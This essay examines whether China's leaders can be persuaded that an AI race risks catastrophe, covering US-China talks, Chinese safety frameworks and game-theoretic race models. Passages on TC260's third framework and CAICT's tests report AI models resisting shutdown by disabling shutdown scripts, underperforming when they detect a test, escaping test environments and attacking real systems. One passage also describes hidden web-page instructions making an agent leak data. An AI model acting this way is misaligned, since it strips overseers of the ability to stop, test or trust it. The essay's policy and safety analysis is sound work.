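# Persuading China's leadership of the catastrophic risks of an AI race

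## The argument for persuading Beijing, and the steps it depends on

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and people in each country cite the other as a reason to keep developing it. Many people building the most advanced systems fear that this race could end in catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or worse. One proposal is to convince China's leaders that the race could be disastrous for China too, so that Beijing and Washington both hold back.

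US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, said on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The remark appears in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026), a Washington think tank's argument for talks about slowing down. The nearest Chinese equivalent came from an industry analyst, not an official. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes the telecom expert Ma Jihua on American companies that call for a slowdown: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

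Bessent's reason, at least on its face, would disappear if China paused, whereas Ma's complaint is about sincerity, and no warning about the technology would answer it. The Center for American Progress noticed the condition in Bessent's reason, but also allowed that Washington might race on whatever China does. Xu Zhijun, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, gave another reason in October, according to 凤凰网's *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026), a Chinese news report. He thought that China probably feels the risks of AI much less than American developers do, and that its model makers should catch up first. He expected that catching up would show them the dangers and bring them to agree with the Americans.

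### The four steps

Persuasion could break this deadlock only if four things held:

1. China's leaders believe that the race could be catastrophic for China.
2. That belief changes what they want to do.
3. They believe that Washington shares the fear and would hold back in return.
4. Each side can see enough of the other's conduct to keep holding back.

Each of the later cases, from Stalin and the atomic bomb to the AI summits of 2026, tests one or more of these steps.

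The first step does not guarantee the second. A government that takes the danger seriously can still try to win quickly, spend heavily on safety research without slowing down, or demand that the other side stop. The Center for American Progress argues that Beijing might care because the Communist Party's core interest is staying in power, and a rogue AI that spread chaos across the country would threaten its rule. But the Center also guesses that the Party thinks the most likely source of such an AI is an American lab rushing out a model under pressure from investors, and that the Party believes its own labs are under control. This inference about the Party's thinking deserves some caution. If it is right, fear of AI gives Beijing a strong reason to want American restraint but a rather weak reason to restrain itself.

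The same analysts argue that serious talks do not require mutual trust, only that both sides understand how severe the risks are. That may well be enough for talks, but restraint requires more, because a government that fully understands the risks will still keep racing if it expects the other side to. Game theorists call this an assurance problem. Each side prefers that both hold back, but will hold back only if it is confident that the other will. If both gain that confidence, they will hold back with or without a treaty.

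### What the danger is, and why a race makes it worse

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. People who fear a catastrophe from such models worry about two routes to it. One is *misuse*, where somebody turns a model to harm, say by attacking critical infrastructure or making a biological weapon. The other is *loss of control*, where people can no longer correct or stop the AI system itself. (Chinese and Western texts define the second term differently, which causes trouble later.)

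Governments find misuse much easier to discuss than loss of control, since the culprit can be someone neither of them likes. Around the time of the Beijing summit in May, Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two sides would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the strongest models. With loss of control, the danger would come from the two countries' own companies, and the most direct remedy is for those companies to slow down, which neither government wants its own companies to do alone.

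A race would make these risks worse mostly because safety work takes time. The Center for American Progress argues that for control of AI to keep up with AI, it needs more time, rather than more chips, energy or capital. Before training or releasing a stronger model, a developer can test it for dangerous abilities, secure it against theft and repair flaws in its training. This takes weeks or months, during which a less careful rival pulls ahead. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, disclosed in November 2026 that the company had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. Sam Altman, who runs its competitor OpenAI, said that OpenAI had also slowed down, "at a real competitive cost".

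Advocates use the term *pacing* for deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. They consider it urgent partly because AI increasingly helps build its own successors, which could shorten the time between model generations until human oversight falls behind.

The companies are also racing against competitors in their own country. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in a piece discussed below, thinks the fiercest pressure on Silicon Valley comes from inside Silicon Valley. If China's leadership were fully convinced, OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete with each other, but the reason Bessent gave for letting them do so would no longer apply.

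A warning can reach Beijing through three kinds of channel. Governments meet in official talks, known as Track 1. Scholars, scientists and former officials meet in unofficial dialogues, known as Track 2. Track 1.5 dialogues also include serving officials, who attend in a private capacity. Scholars can explore ideas more freely than officials, who mostly speak from instructions, but only officials can commit their governments.

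### Who would have to believe it

The final say in China belongs to Xi Jinping, who heads the Party and the state, and the few other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making body. Among the ministries and agencies beneath them, the Cyberspace Administration writes and enforces rules for public AI services, the Foreign Ministry represents China in international negotiations, the Ministry of Science and Technology steers state research, and the Ministry of State Security, which runs civilian intelligence, watches for foreign threats. Officials in each would probably interpret a warning about runaway AI differently. For example, a regulator may take it as a case for compulsory testing, while an intelligence officer may take it as an American manoeuvre.

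The economic planners matter too, and because they see AI as a technology for industry, they may not think that warnings about a catastrophic race to build something uncontrollable apply to them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes an article in the *People's Daily* in which the National Development and Reform Commission, the top planning body, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. China's main blueprint for the technology, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading applications through industry and does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks.

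The warning could still be right, because Chinese companies do train models near the frontier, whatever the planners intend. Qi quotes a JPMorgan analysis which found that several Chinese open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify) came close to American capabilities in the summer of 2026. But step one involves persuading these officials that their situation differs from the one they describe, not just passing on a fact.

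Expert advice reaches the leadership through advisory committees, state laboratories and universities, and occasionally through lectures to the Politburo itself. Gao Wen, a computer scientist, has used all of these routes. Gao directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, sits on the national strategic advisory committee on AI, and lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, Faisal reports, Gao rejected American calls for a slowdown, saying "Development is paramount." Gao made an exception, supporting restrictions on systems that can exceed their original design parameters or change their own objectives without human direction, which is close to a description of loss of control. Gao therefore accepts that a dangerous class of system could exist, which is step one of the argument, but still opposes slowing down, and so does not accept step two in the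 form the argument needs.

Gao's colleagues did not all agree. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, with strict safety requirements like those in civil aviation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set for it. Outsiders cannot be sure how closely such public remarks match what advisers tell the leadership in private.

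### From indifference to suspicion

Around 2023 the main objection was that the first step was hopeless. Contributors to online forums about AI risk, at least one of them writing from inside China, argued that AI safety meant nothing to China's leaders. One compared the situation to a Saudi king telephoning President Obama to ask for a ban on American technology companies, in case they accidentally killed God. Some Western observers had taken new Chinese guidelines on AI as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty. The sceptics thought this naive, because a country can regulate its nuclear power stations without intending to give up nuclear weapons. They thought Chinese scientists who used the language of AI safety were saying what their Western partners expected of them. They also argued that a scientist who took the idea to a friend in the Politburo would have to explain why the Americans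 asking for limits came from the same country that was cutting off China's supply of chips. The Biden administration had greatly expanded US export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022.

Other contributors objected that the sceptics had cited almost no Chinese sources. They argued that many senior Chinese leaders had trained as engineers and might listen to a technical argument where a moral one would fail. They added that these leaders might also listen to a personal appeal from an American president, though they would never listen to a forum post. Everyone was guessing to some degree, but later events have supported the point about chips.

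By September 2026 the diagnosis had changed. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, argued that getting China to take the risks seriously was no longer the challenge. The challenge was to persuade its officials that "AI safety is not another name for holding China back". Thorbecke could point to Xi's call in July to keep AI under human control, and to the annual review of Chinese AI safety by Concordia AI, a consultancy based in Beijing. Concordia found that monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier safety had grown by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, and that official concern had moved from what AI systems can say to what they can do. (In 2023 one of the sceptics had named Concordia, under its Chinese name Anyuan, as the only significant AI safety group in the country.)

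This evidence supports a weaker claim than Thorbecke's. Papers show what researchers work on, which is only weak evidence of what the Standing Committee believes. Concordia also found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release over the past year, and neither Xu nor Gao talks like someone who expects a disaster. The public language has clearly changed. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published in the *Global Times*, reported Chinese experts' view that even the winner of an AI race could not escape its risks. That is very nearly step one, but the experts concluded that *Washington* should stop treating AI as a contest.

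Thorbecke is more convincing about the suspicion itself. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had warned that safety talks could turn into another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. American advocates of a slowdown have given some grounds for that fear. Qi points out that Amodei's essay of September 2026 called for both slower progress and tighter chip controls on China. American talk of winning also reaches Chinese readers. The day after Bessent's remarks of 8 September, 新浪财经's *美财长急了：如果中国赢了AI竞争，美国将没有后天* (2026), a short dispatch on a Chinese financial news site, carried his warning that if China won, America would have no "day after tomorrow". A Chinese reader would learn from it that Washington is afraid of losing, but nothing in it suggests that Washington is afraid of the technology, which is what step three requires.

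Such talk also weakens the people in China best placed to make the case. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. Sacks told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting there had said this line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

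Thorbecke proposes giving up on trust and aiming for visibility instead. Each side should learn enough about what the other fears, and what it is doing about those fears, that suspicion stops serving as an excuse for recklessness. Thorbecke quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who expects that without such visibility each side will "assume the worst", namely that the other is sacrificing safety to build the most powerful system. Thorbecke hopes that progress on the fourth step will make up for weakness in the third.

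Each side may be able to see whether the other is holding back, but the tools for doing so have drawn suspicion in China. 虎嗅网's *美国AI巨头集体呼吁放慢前沿模型能力 背后是资本、安全与竞争的三重博弈* (2026), a commentary by Li Yuhua on a Chinese business site, likens the proposed joint slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the host's side planned to murder the guest. In Li's view, China could join on American terms or take the blame for refusing. Li argues that if a slowdown came to depend on model testing, monitoring of computing power and outside verification, existing American industry standards could become the international template and limit China's room to catch up.

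In November 2026 Bessent described a US–China dialogue in which the two sides would compare methods of testing advanced models and tell each other about serious incidents. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue included no commitment to slow down, so neither side has yet agreed to a restraint that the other could check.

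## What China's leaders say and do about losing control of AI

Chinese officials have said for almost a decade that AI should stay "controllable". The State Council's national AI plan of July 2017, which aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI by 2030, used the word in a sentence about minimising risks. It may not have referred to runaway machines. "Control" in Chinese AI policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies explains in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from the summer of 2026. Officials began to describe an AI that nobody controls only after the 2017 plan.

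### How the wording sharpened

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, was among the first Chinese officials to warn about losing control of AI. He told the Security Council in July 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse", and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The quotations come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. MIRI wants to show that Beijing is ready to coordinate, so the memo quotes the most hopeful sentences and leaves out most of their context.

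The Party was slower to describe the danger in its own documents. In July 2024 a plenum of the Central Committee, which sets policy for years, promised a system for supervising AI safety but didn't say what the danger was. Two months later TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration, described one in its first AI Safety Governance Framework. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the framework said nobody could rule out a future AI that gathers outside resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control.

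At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, warned that if "reckless competition among countries" continued, the world would face a "gray rhino", a likely and obvious danger that people ignore. This may be the closest that anyone at the top of the Party has come in public to naming the race as the problem. But Ding also compared safety to the brakes of a car on a highway, according to *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's newsletter. A driver who doesn't trust the brakes can't confidently press the accelerator, so the comparison implies that safety lets a country go fast.

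At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi asked for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". But the official account, Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), focused on self-reliance, practical applications and mobilising the whole country's resources.

TC260's second framework, in September 2025, was much more specific about catastrophe. It named a trigger for the runaway scenario, a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), the framework calls for humans to keep the final say at critical stages and for developers to build in "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. The framework also warned that terrorists might use AI to learn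 about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In a commentary on the regulator's website, reported by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new principle a "major leap" and said the framework's aims included protecting humanity's long-term survival.

In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. The agencies ask developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, and say that users should have the final decision over what it does. In June Premier Li Qiang told a forum in Dalian that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delayed regulation. The quotation comes from a machine-written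 summary in OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), so it may not match Li's exact words.

Xi himself used the phrase on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the official English version, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he asks for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control", and near the end he says that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Arcesati believes this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. In January, Xi had given a similar warning about future technologies in general at a Politburo session. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, adds that safety used to come at the bottom of leaders' speeches, if at all, and that this time Xi gave it a prominent place.

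MIRI reads a good deal into the speech by reporting it as a warning that AI could escape human control. Xi did not say how people might lose control, how likely this was or how bad it would be. Right after the line about human control, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar Chinese complaint about American technology restrictions. He also used the horse metaphor from 2023, but more positively, saying he wanted "this fine steed of AI" to gallop "with both speed and stability".

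The most alarming official text so far, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), appeared two months later. It opens by observing that AI has begun to accelerate its own development, with models improving their own algorithms, and raises the question of whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. It calls for research into shared norms for catastrophic AI risks. A boxed passage describes reported cases of models refusing to shut down and rewriting or disabling the shutdown script, deliberately performing badly after detecting that they were in a test, and breaking out of the test environment into real outside systems.

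In 2024 the framework said a runaway AI could not be ruled out, in 2025 it outlined how one might arise, and in 2026 it listed incidents. The list casts doubt on the 2025 remedy, since a one-click stop is little use against a model that disables the stop script. But the same framework calls innovation and development the "first priority" in the paragraph that mentions catastrophic risk.

### One Chinese word for several dangers

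In Chinese documents, *shikong* (失控, "loss of control") can mean several things, including the usual Western sense of an AI that people can no longer correct or stop.

In the agent guidelines, "loss of control" refers to a product that misbehaves while it is running, for instance by exceeding its permissions. The 2025 framework includes the risk of losing control over *knowledge* of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. English-speaking specialists would call this misuse, because the wrong people have learned something from an AI that may be working perfectly. A third meaning is the runaway scenario, in which an AI seeks power. Arcesati points to a fourth, broader idea in an essay that the Party's main theory journal published the day before Xi's speech. In that essay, human control includes preserving people's own judgment and power as AI becomes widespread, so humans could presumably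 lose control without any machine disobeying them.

Sheehan and Singer write that the Party fears AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control". For a Party official, losing human control and losing Party control may be the same fear, so nobody has to convince the Party that losing control is bad. But stopping a capable system from acting against its operators is a different task from controlling what software outputs, and officials may confuse the two because the Party has long experience of the second. A content filter checks what a model writes, whereas the models in the 2026 framework's box were hiding what they did.

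The ambiguity matters most when governments negotiate. Suppose both sides sign a statement that AI must remain under human control. An American safety researcher may read it as a promise not to train a system that nobody could stop, while a Chinese regulator may read it as a rule that agents need access limits and activity logs. Both could sign in good faith, but only the first reading would limit which systems they train.

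### The spy chief's list

On 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released its third framework, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin published an article on AI in the Cyberspace Administration's journal. *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a summary by the Chinese financial site 金融界, lists the six risks he named, which combine two fears and omit a third.

Chen's first fear is for Party rule. More than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026, and Chen warns that "hostile forces" can use generative AI to cheaply mass-produce political rumours, forged videos and fake commenters. He calls this a direct threat to "political security, institutional security, and ideological security", as translated in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026).

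Chen's other fear is of foreigners with better models. Chen names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that hacking has entered a phase of "AI versus AI", in which some countries can find software flaws in bulk and chain them into attacks on China's critical infrastructure. Martin notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China, or mention China's own hacking. The third risk on Chen's list is foreign spies using AI to collect Chinese data. The fourth is technology controls and closed American models, which Chen treats as a form of monopoly. The sixth is that the military with better algorithms will see and strike first.

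None of Chen's six points is about an AI beyond anyone's control. The closest is the fifth, on the strain on social governance, where Chen mentions opaque algorithms, unclear responsibility for automated decisions and laws that lag behind the technology. These are administrative problems, and none involves a system that resists correction.

Watching for subversion and foreign threats is Chen's job, so his list would probably look like this whatever the Standing Committee thought about runaway AI. Three days before the article, Concordia had headed an issue of its newsletter "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". Different parts of the state seem to worry about different things, and outsiders cannot see whose worry counts for more with Xi. Some commentary therefore concludes too much from Chen's list. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) says that the Party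 worries above all about its grip on the political process. *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (The News International, 2026) contrasts Americans who fear that AI will surpass humans with a China that fears for the authority of Party and state.

Still, if the danger is an American model in hostile hands, as Chen fears, it is fairly clear that China should want limits on American models, as well as strong models and defences of its own. Chen's article, in the English version by Cowhig (2026), in *2026*, calls AI "the main arena of global technological competition" and treats innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wants a comprehensive risk control system built quickly, to keep the technology's development healthy and orderly. Someone could agree with all of this and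 see no reason for a Chinese laboratory to slow down.

### What the state has done about it

Beijing can impose strict rules on its AI companies when it wants to. Public-facing AI services must pass a government security review and register before launch, a stricter rule than most American developers face. But Sheehan and Singer find that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. The two researchers did not expect that to change.

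China has issued mostly guidance on loss of control, and none of TC260's three frameworks is law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that after its rules on generative AI, the Cyberspace Administration stopped rushing out new binding law and worked through TC260 instead. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI, but *AI Safety in China* judged that it created no new binding obligations for developers. Two groups of prominent legal scholars want a comprehensive AI law to cover extreme risks, and a Foreign Ministry official said in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into legislation. Outsiders don't know whether or when such a law will come.

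Guidance in China tends to turn into binding standards faster than it does in the United States. The first framework led within four months to a draft plan for a system of technical standards, some of which have since taken effect. The finished standards that Sheehan and Singer mention concern labels on AI-generated content, so rules about content again came first.

The state can also move fast when a danger is immediate. Early in 2026 an open-source agent called OpenClaw, nicknamed "the lobster", spread rapidly in China, and within about two months agent safety had become a national concern. *AI Safety in China* tracked the government's response. The industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In mid-March the national cyber-emergency team explained how hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data. A week later the Ministry of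 State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which drew more than a million views on one social network. TC260 drafted a practice guide covering the agent's use from installation to removal.

TC260 also set up a working group on AI safety that March. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, asked members to anticipate frontier risks. The priorities that TC260 published two weeks later were more immediate: grading the security of applications, assessing companies' maturity, chatbots that imitate people, agents, guardrails and data protection. A 90-page TC260 study of agents, which Concordia covered in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, identified 11 threats, mostly near-term problems such as data leaks. But it also proposed limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

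The state's most explicit ranking of this risk comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. In its 2025 safety report, CAICT acknowledged that an artificial general intelligence might escape control, but gave this a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely to happen soon, according to *AI Safety in China*. CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, released in February 2026, added deception, self-awareness and loss of control, but the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these. In 2025, CAICT had published results on just two topics, made-up answers and the security of coding models, although its original benchmark was broader.

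Chinese developers are uneven in a similar way. Concordia AI's annual review found that frontier safety research was growing quickly, but half of the leading developers published no test results. The consultancy also runs its own tests of frontier models, and it headlined the early 2026 results "Misuse Safeguards Improve while Loss-of-control Safety Stagnates". Later issues of its *AI Safety in China* report a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi model. The Kimi curbs give up real capability, but a company imposed them, and they address misuse rather than loss of control.

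Open-weight models are probably the hardest test of the state's conduct, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Framework 3.0 admits that users can strip out such a model's safety mechanisms and that its developer cannot repair every copy. The previous version also recognised the problem, but proposed only that assessment "should be strengthened". Xi nonetheless encouraged open source in his Shanghai speech. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China gives a commercial and strategic reason: popular free models could make much of the world depend on Chinese technology. There is also a respectable safety argument. That July, the model library Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate a break-in, after more restricted American models had proved less useful. But someone who thought a Chinese model might soon escape human control would surely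 want to be able to recall it.

The state also hasn't tried to limit the scale of training. At the conference where Xi spoke, Huawei showed a system that links 8,192 chips, which Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes as a way to make up for weaker individual chips. Chinese developers were still training most frontier models on foreign hardware that they accessed through partners abroad. A shortage of chips is holding them back, and they are working hard to end it.

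### Three readings of the record

All this could be diplomacy. Lu suggests that decision makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem when Chinese models lagged, but that now the models are near the frontier, Beijing gains from showing foreign customers and governments that it shares their worries. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. Xi's audience in Shanghai was partly foreign, and he used the occasion to promote a new Chinese-led AI organisation to developing countries.

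China's warnings about losing control of AI don't seem to be meant mainly for foreigners, because they are more specific in papers for domestic officials than in speeches to foreign audiences. Xi mentioned loss of control in a few general phrases, while TC260 wrote about models that copy themselves and disable their shutdown scripts. TC260 publishes its frameworks in English, and it presented the first as a contribution to China's global diplomacy. But Sheehan and Singer point out that it released the second at China's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, a week before a UN meeting where it could have reached a much bigger foreign audience. They conclude that the text was mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) records that the third framework came out at the same annual event.

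There is therefore a decent case that the technical bureaucracy is sincerely concerned, but a weaker one for the leadership. Beijing has not publicly delayed a model, capped a training run or given up a market because it feared losing control of AI. Such a sacrifice would show sincerity because an insincere government would not make it. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a May 2026 interview with Sheehan and Julian Gewirtz, another China specialist, says that safety has "risen much higher on the agenda" but that China's leaders "haven't made up their mind on what they think of it".

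China's leaders most likely are concerned about losing control of AI, but rank that concern below growth and the security of the regime. This would explain why the frameworks discuss human survival while the binding rules deal with content, and why Framework 3.0 names development as the first priority. Sheehan and Singer reached much the same view in 2025, writing that China "currently weighs development opportunities more heavily than risk in both rhetoric and practice".

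CAICT ranked loss of control low partly because it seemed unlikely to happen soon, not because it seemed impossible or harmless. The ranking could therefore change if the forecast does. Zhang Yaqin, a prominent Tsinghua professor who takes AI risks seriously, said in a December 2025 lecture that truly autonomous general AI would take 15 to 20 years. A medium-to-low priority is sensible on that timetable. It is harder to justify if AI is already improving itself, as a framework says nine months later. Arguing about when AI could escape human control would probably do more to persuade Beijing than arguing about whether it could, since official documents have acknowledged the possibility since 2024.

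Even a shorter timetable might not produce restraint. In October 2026, after several companies disclosed that their models had broken out of tests, CAICT's Hu Naying (2026) reported in *AI越界警示* that CAICT had reproduced some of this behaviour. Under certain test conditions, frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems. Hu saw a widening gap between what models can do and what restrains them, and limited time to act before the risks spread, but did not think the incidents proved that AI was generally out of control. Hu's proposals included cutting models off from the network instead of relying on a prompt that says "no internet access", independently testing highly autonomous models before release, and sharing methods with other countries for handling incidents. American advocates of pacing describe the same gap, but Hu wants safety work to speed up and does not propose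 delaying the models.

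## When belief in catastrophe changes a government's best choice

A government can fear an AI race and still judge that its best choice is to keep racing. So officials like Hu may be sincere in their warnings even if their government keeps racing. A simple game shows how strong the fear must be, and what else the government must believe, before holding back becomes the better choice.

### A race between two governments

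Suppose two governments each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race towards much more powerful AI or hold back. Winning is worth 100 to a government and losing is worth 20. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each gets 60 on average. If both hold back, each gets 70, because slower development still brings most of the benefits. A catastrophe is worth 0 to everyone.

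Suppose a government believes the chance of catastrophe is *p* if both governments race, *q* if only one does, and zero if neither does. Racing alone is then worth 100(1 − *q*), and both racing is worth 60(1 − *p*). Holding back while the other races is worth 20(1 − *q*), because a catastrophe would also hit the government that held back.

These numbers are made up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which uses similar payoffs to dispute the case for racing, warns against putting much weight on anything beyond the order of the payoffs. The same caution applies to the exact thresholds below.

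A government that sees no risk should always race. Against a restrained rival, it gets 100 by racing and 70 by holding back. Against a racing rival, it gets 60 by racing and 20 by holding back. Both governments reason this way, so both race and get 60 each, although they would get 70 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't solve it, because each side gains by breaking the promise.

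Moderate fear of catastrophe doesn't make restraint the best choice either. Suppose leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if one side races and 30% if both do. Most people would find those odds terrifying, but if the leaders simply weigh each outcome by its probability, racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. Restraint becomes the better response to a restrained rival only when *q*, the chance of catastrophe if one side races, passes 30%, because 100(1 − *q*) then falls below 70.

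| Risk if one races (*q*) | Risk if both race (*p*) | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | How likely the rival must be to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 70 | 100 | 60 | 20 | Racing pays regardless |
| 20% | 30% | 70 | 80 | 42 | 16 | Racing pays regardless |
| 35% | 40% | 70 | 65 | 36 | 13 | 82% |
| 40% | 50% | 70 | 60 | 30 | 12 | 64% |
| 50% | 60% | 70 | 50 | 24 | 10 | 41% |
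| 40% | 85% | 70 | 60 | 9 | 12 | Holding back pays regardless |

In the row with risks of 40% and 50%, a government gains 10 by holding back if its rival also holds back (70 instead of 60), but loses 18 by holding back if the rival races (12 instead of 30). If *r* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is at least as good as racing when 10*r* ≥ 18(1 − *r*), or when *r* is at least 18/28 (about 64%).

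This is the assurance problem again, also called a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but each may go after a hare if he doubts that the other will stay. Similarly, neither government wants to change course alone, whether both are holding back or both are racing. A government that fears catastrophe more needs less confidence that the other will hold back, 41% instead of 82% in the table, so persuading it of the danger can partly make up for a lack of trust.

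A government would hold back alone only if it thought its own entry into the race added much danger. With *q* at 40%, *p* would have to exceed 80%. If a government thinks one racer is as dangerous as two, so that *p* equals *q*, holding back alone is never its best choice, however high the risk. Beijing may be close to this view if, as the Center for American Progress guessed, the Party fears American labs and trusts its own.

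Suppose Beijing believes the risks are 40% and 50%, while Washington believes they are zero. Washington races. Beijing expects this and races too, because racing is worth 30 to it and holding back only 12. Persuasion has made Beijing more afraid without changing what it does. The outcome is the same if Washington is secretly just as afraid but Beijing puts the chance of American restraint below 64%. This is why Bessent's comments about what would happen if China *won* matter in Beijing.

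The payoffs can also change in ways that make restraint less attractive. Joint restraint is worth 70 to Beijing only if Beijing thinks the terms are fair. If it expects a slowdown to keep China in second place and values that at 50, the risk from one racer has to exceed 50% before restraint can be the better choice. A warning can also increase the value of winning, since an AI powerful enough to destroy a country would be very useful to anyone who could control it. If winning is worth 150 and joint restraint is still worth 70, *q* has to exceed 53%.

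### What two players and one move leave out

A government that fears catastrophe would have to restrain all of its country's competing AI companies at once. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a harder version of this problem, in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. Probably few of these could compete at the frontier, but an agreement between two governments would not bind programmes in other countries.

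Real races also take many moves. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race as a series of rounds in which two teams each follow or skip safety precautions. A team that skips them moves faster and takes a bigger share of that round's market, but the chance of disaster rises with the number of times the winner has skipped them. Repetition lets a team try restraint for one round and see what the other does, but it also rewards skipping precautions long before anyone wins. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a government that races makes its opponent more likely to race, an influence that isn't possible in the one-move game.

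Governments can also restrain themselves partially, by requiring tests or delaying one kind of system. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper named after the UN's nuclear agency, analyses a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer if both countries do better inside it. If Beijing values a slowdown at only 50, shared technology might make up the difference.

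### Knowing the rival's strength

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who builds the AI, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

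In this model, teams that know more about capabilities take more risks. With two teams, full enmity and a maximum capability of 2, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows its rival's. A leading team that sees its rival close behind has a reason to cut safety. Halving enmity lowers the last two figures to 19% and 23%.

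The information in the model is about how capable the teams are. Every team already knows exactly how dangerous it is to cut safety, so the model doesn't cover what happens when a team learns about the danger itself. Its result is therefore not an argument against warning Beijing.

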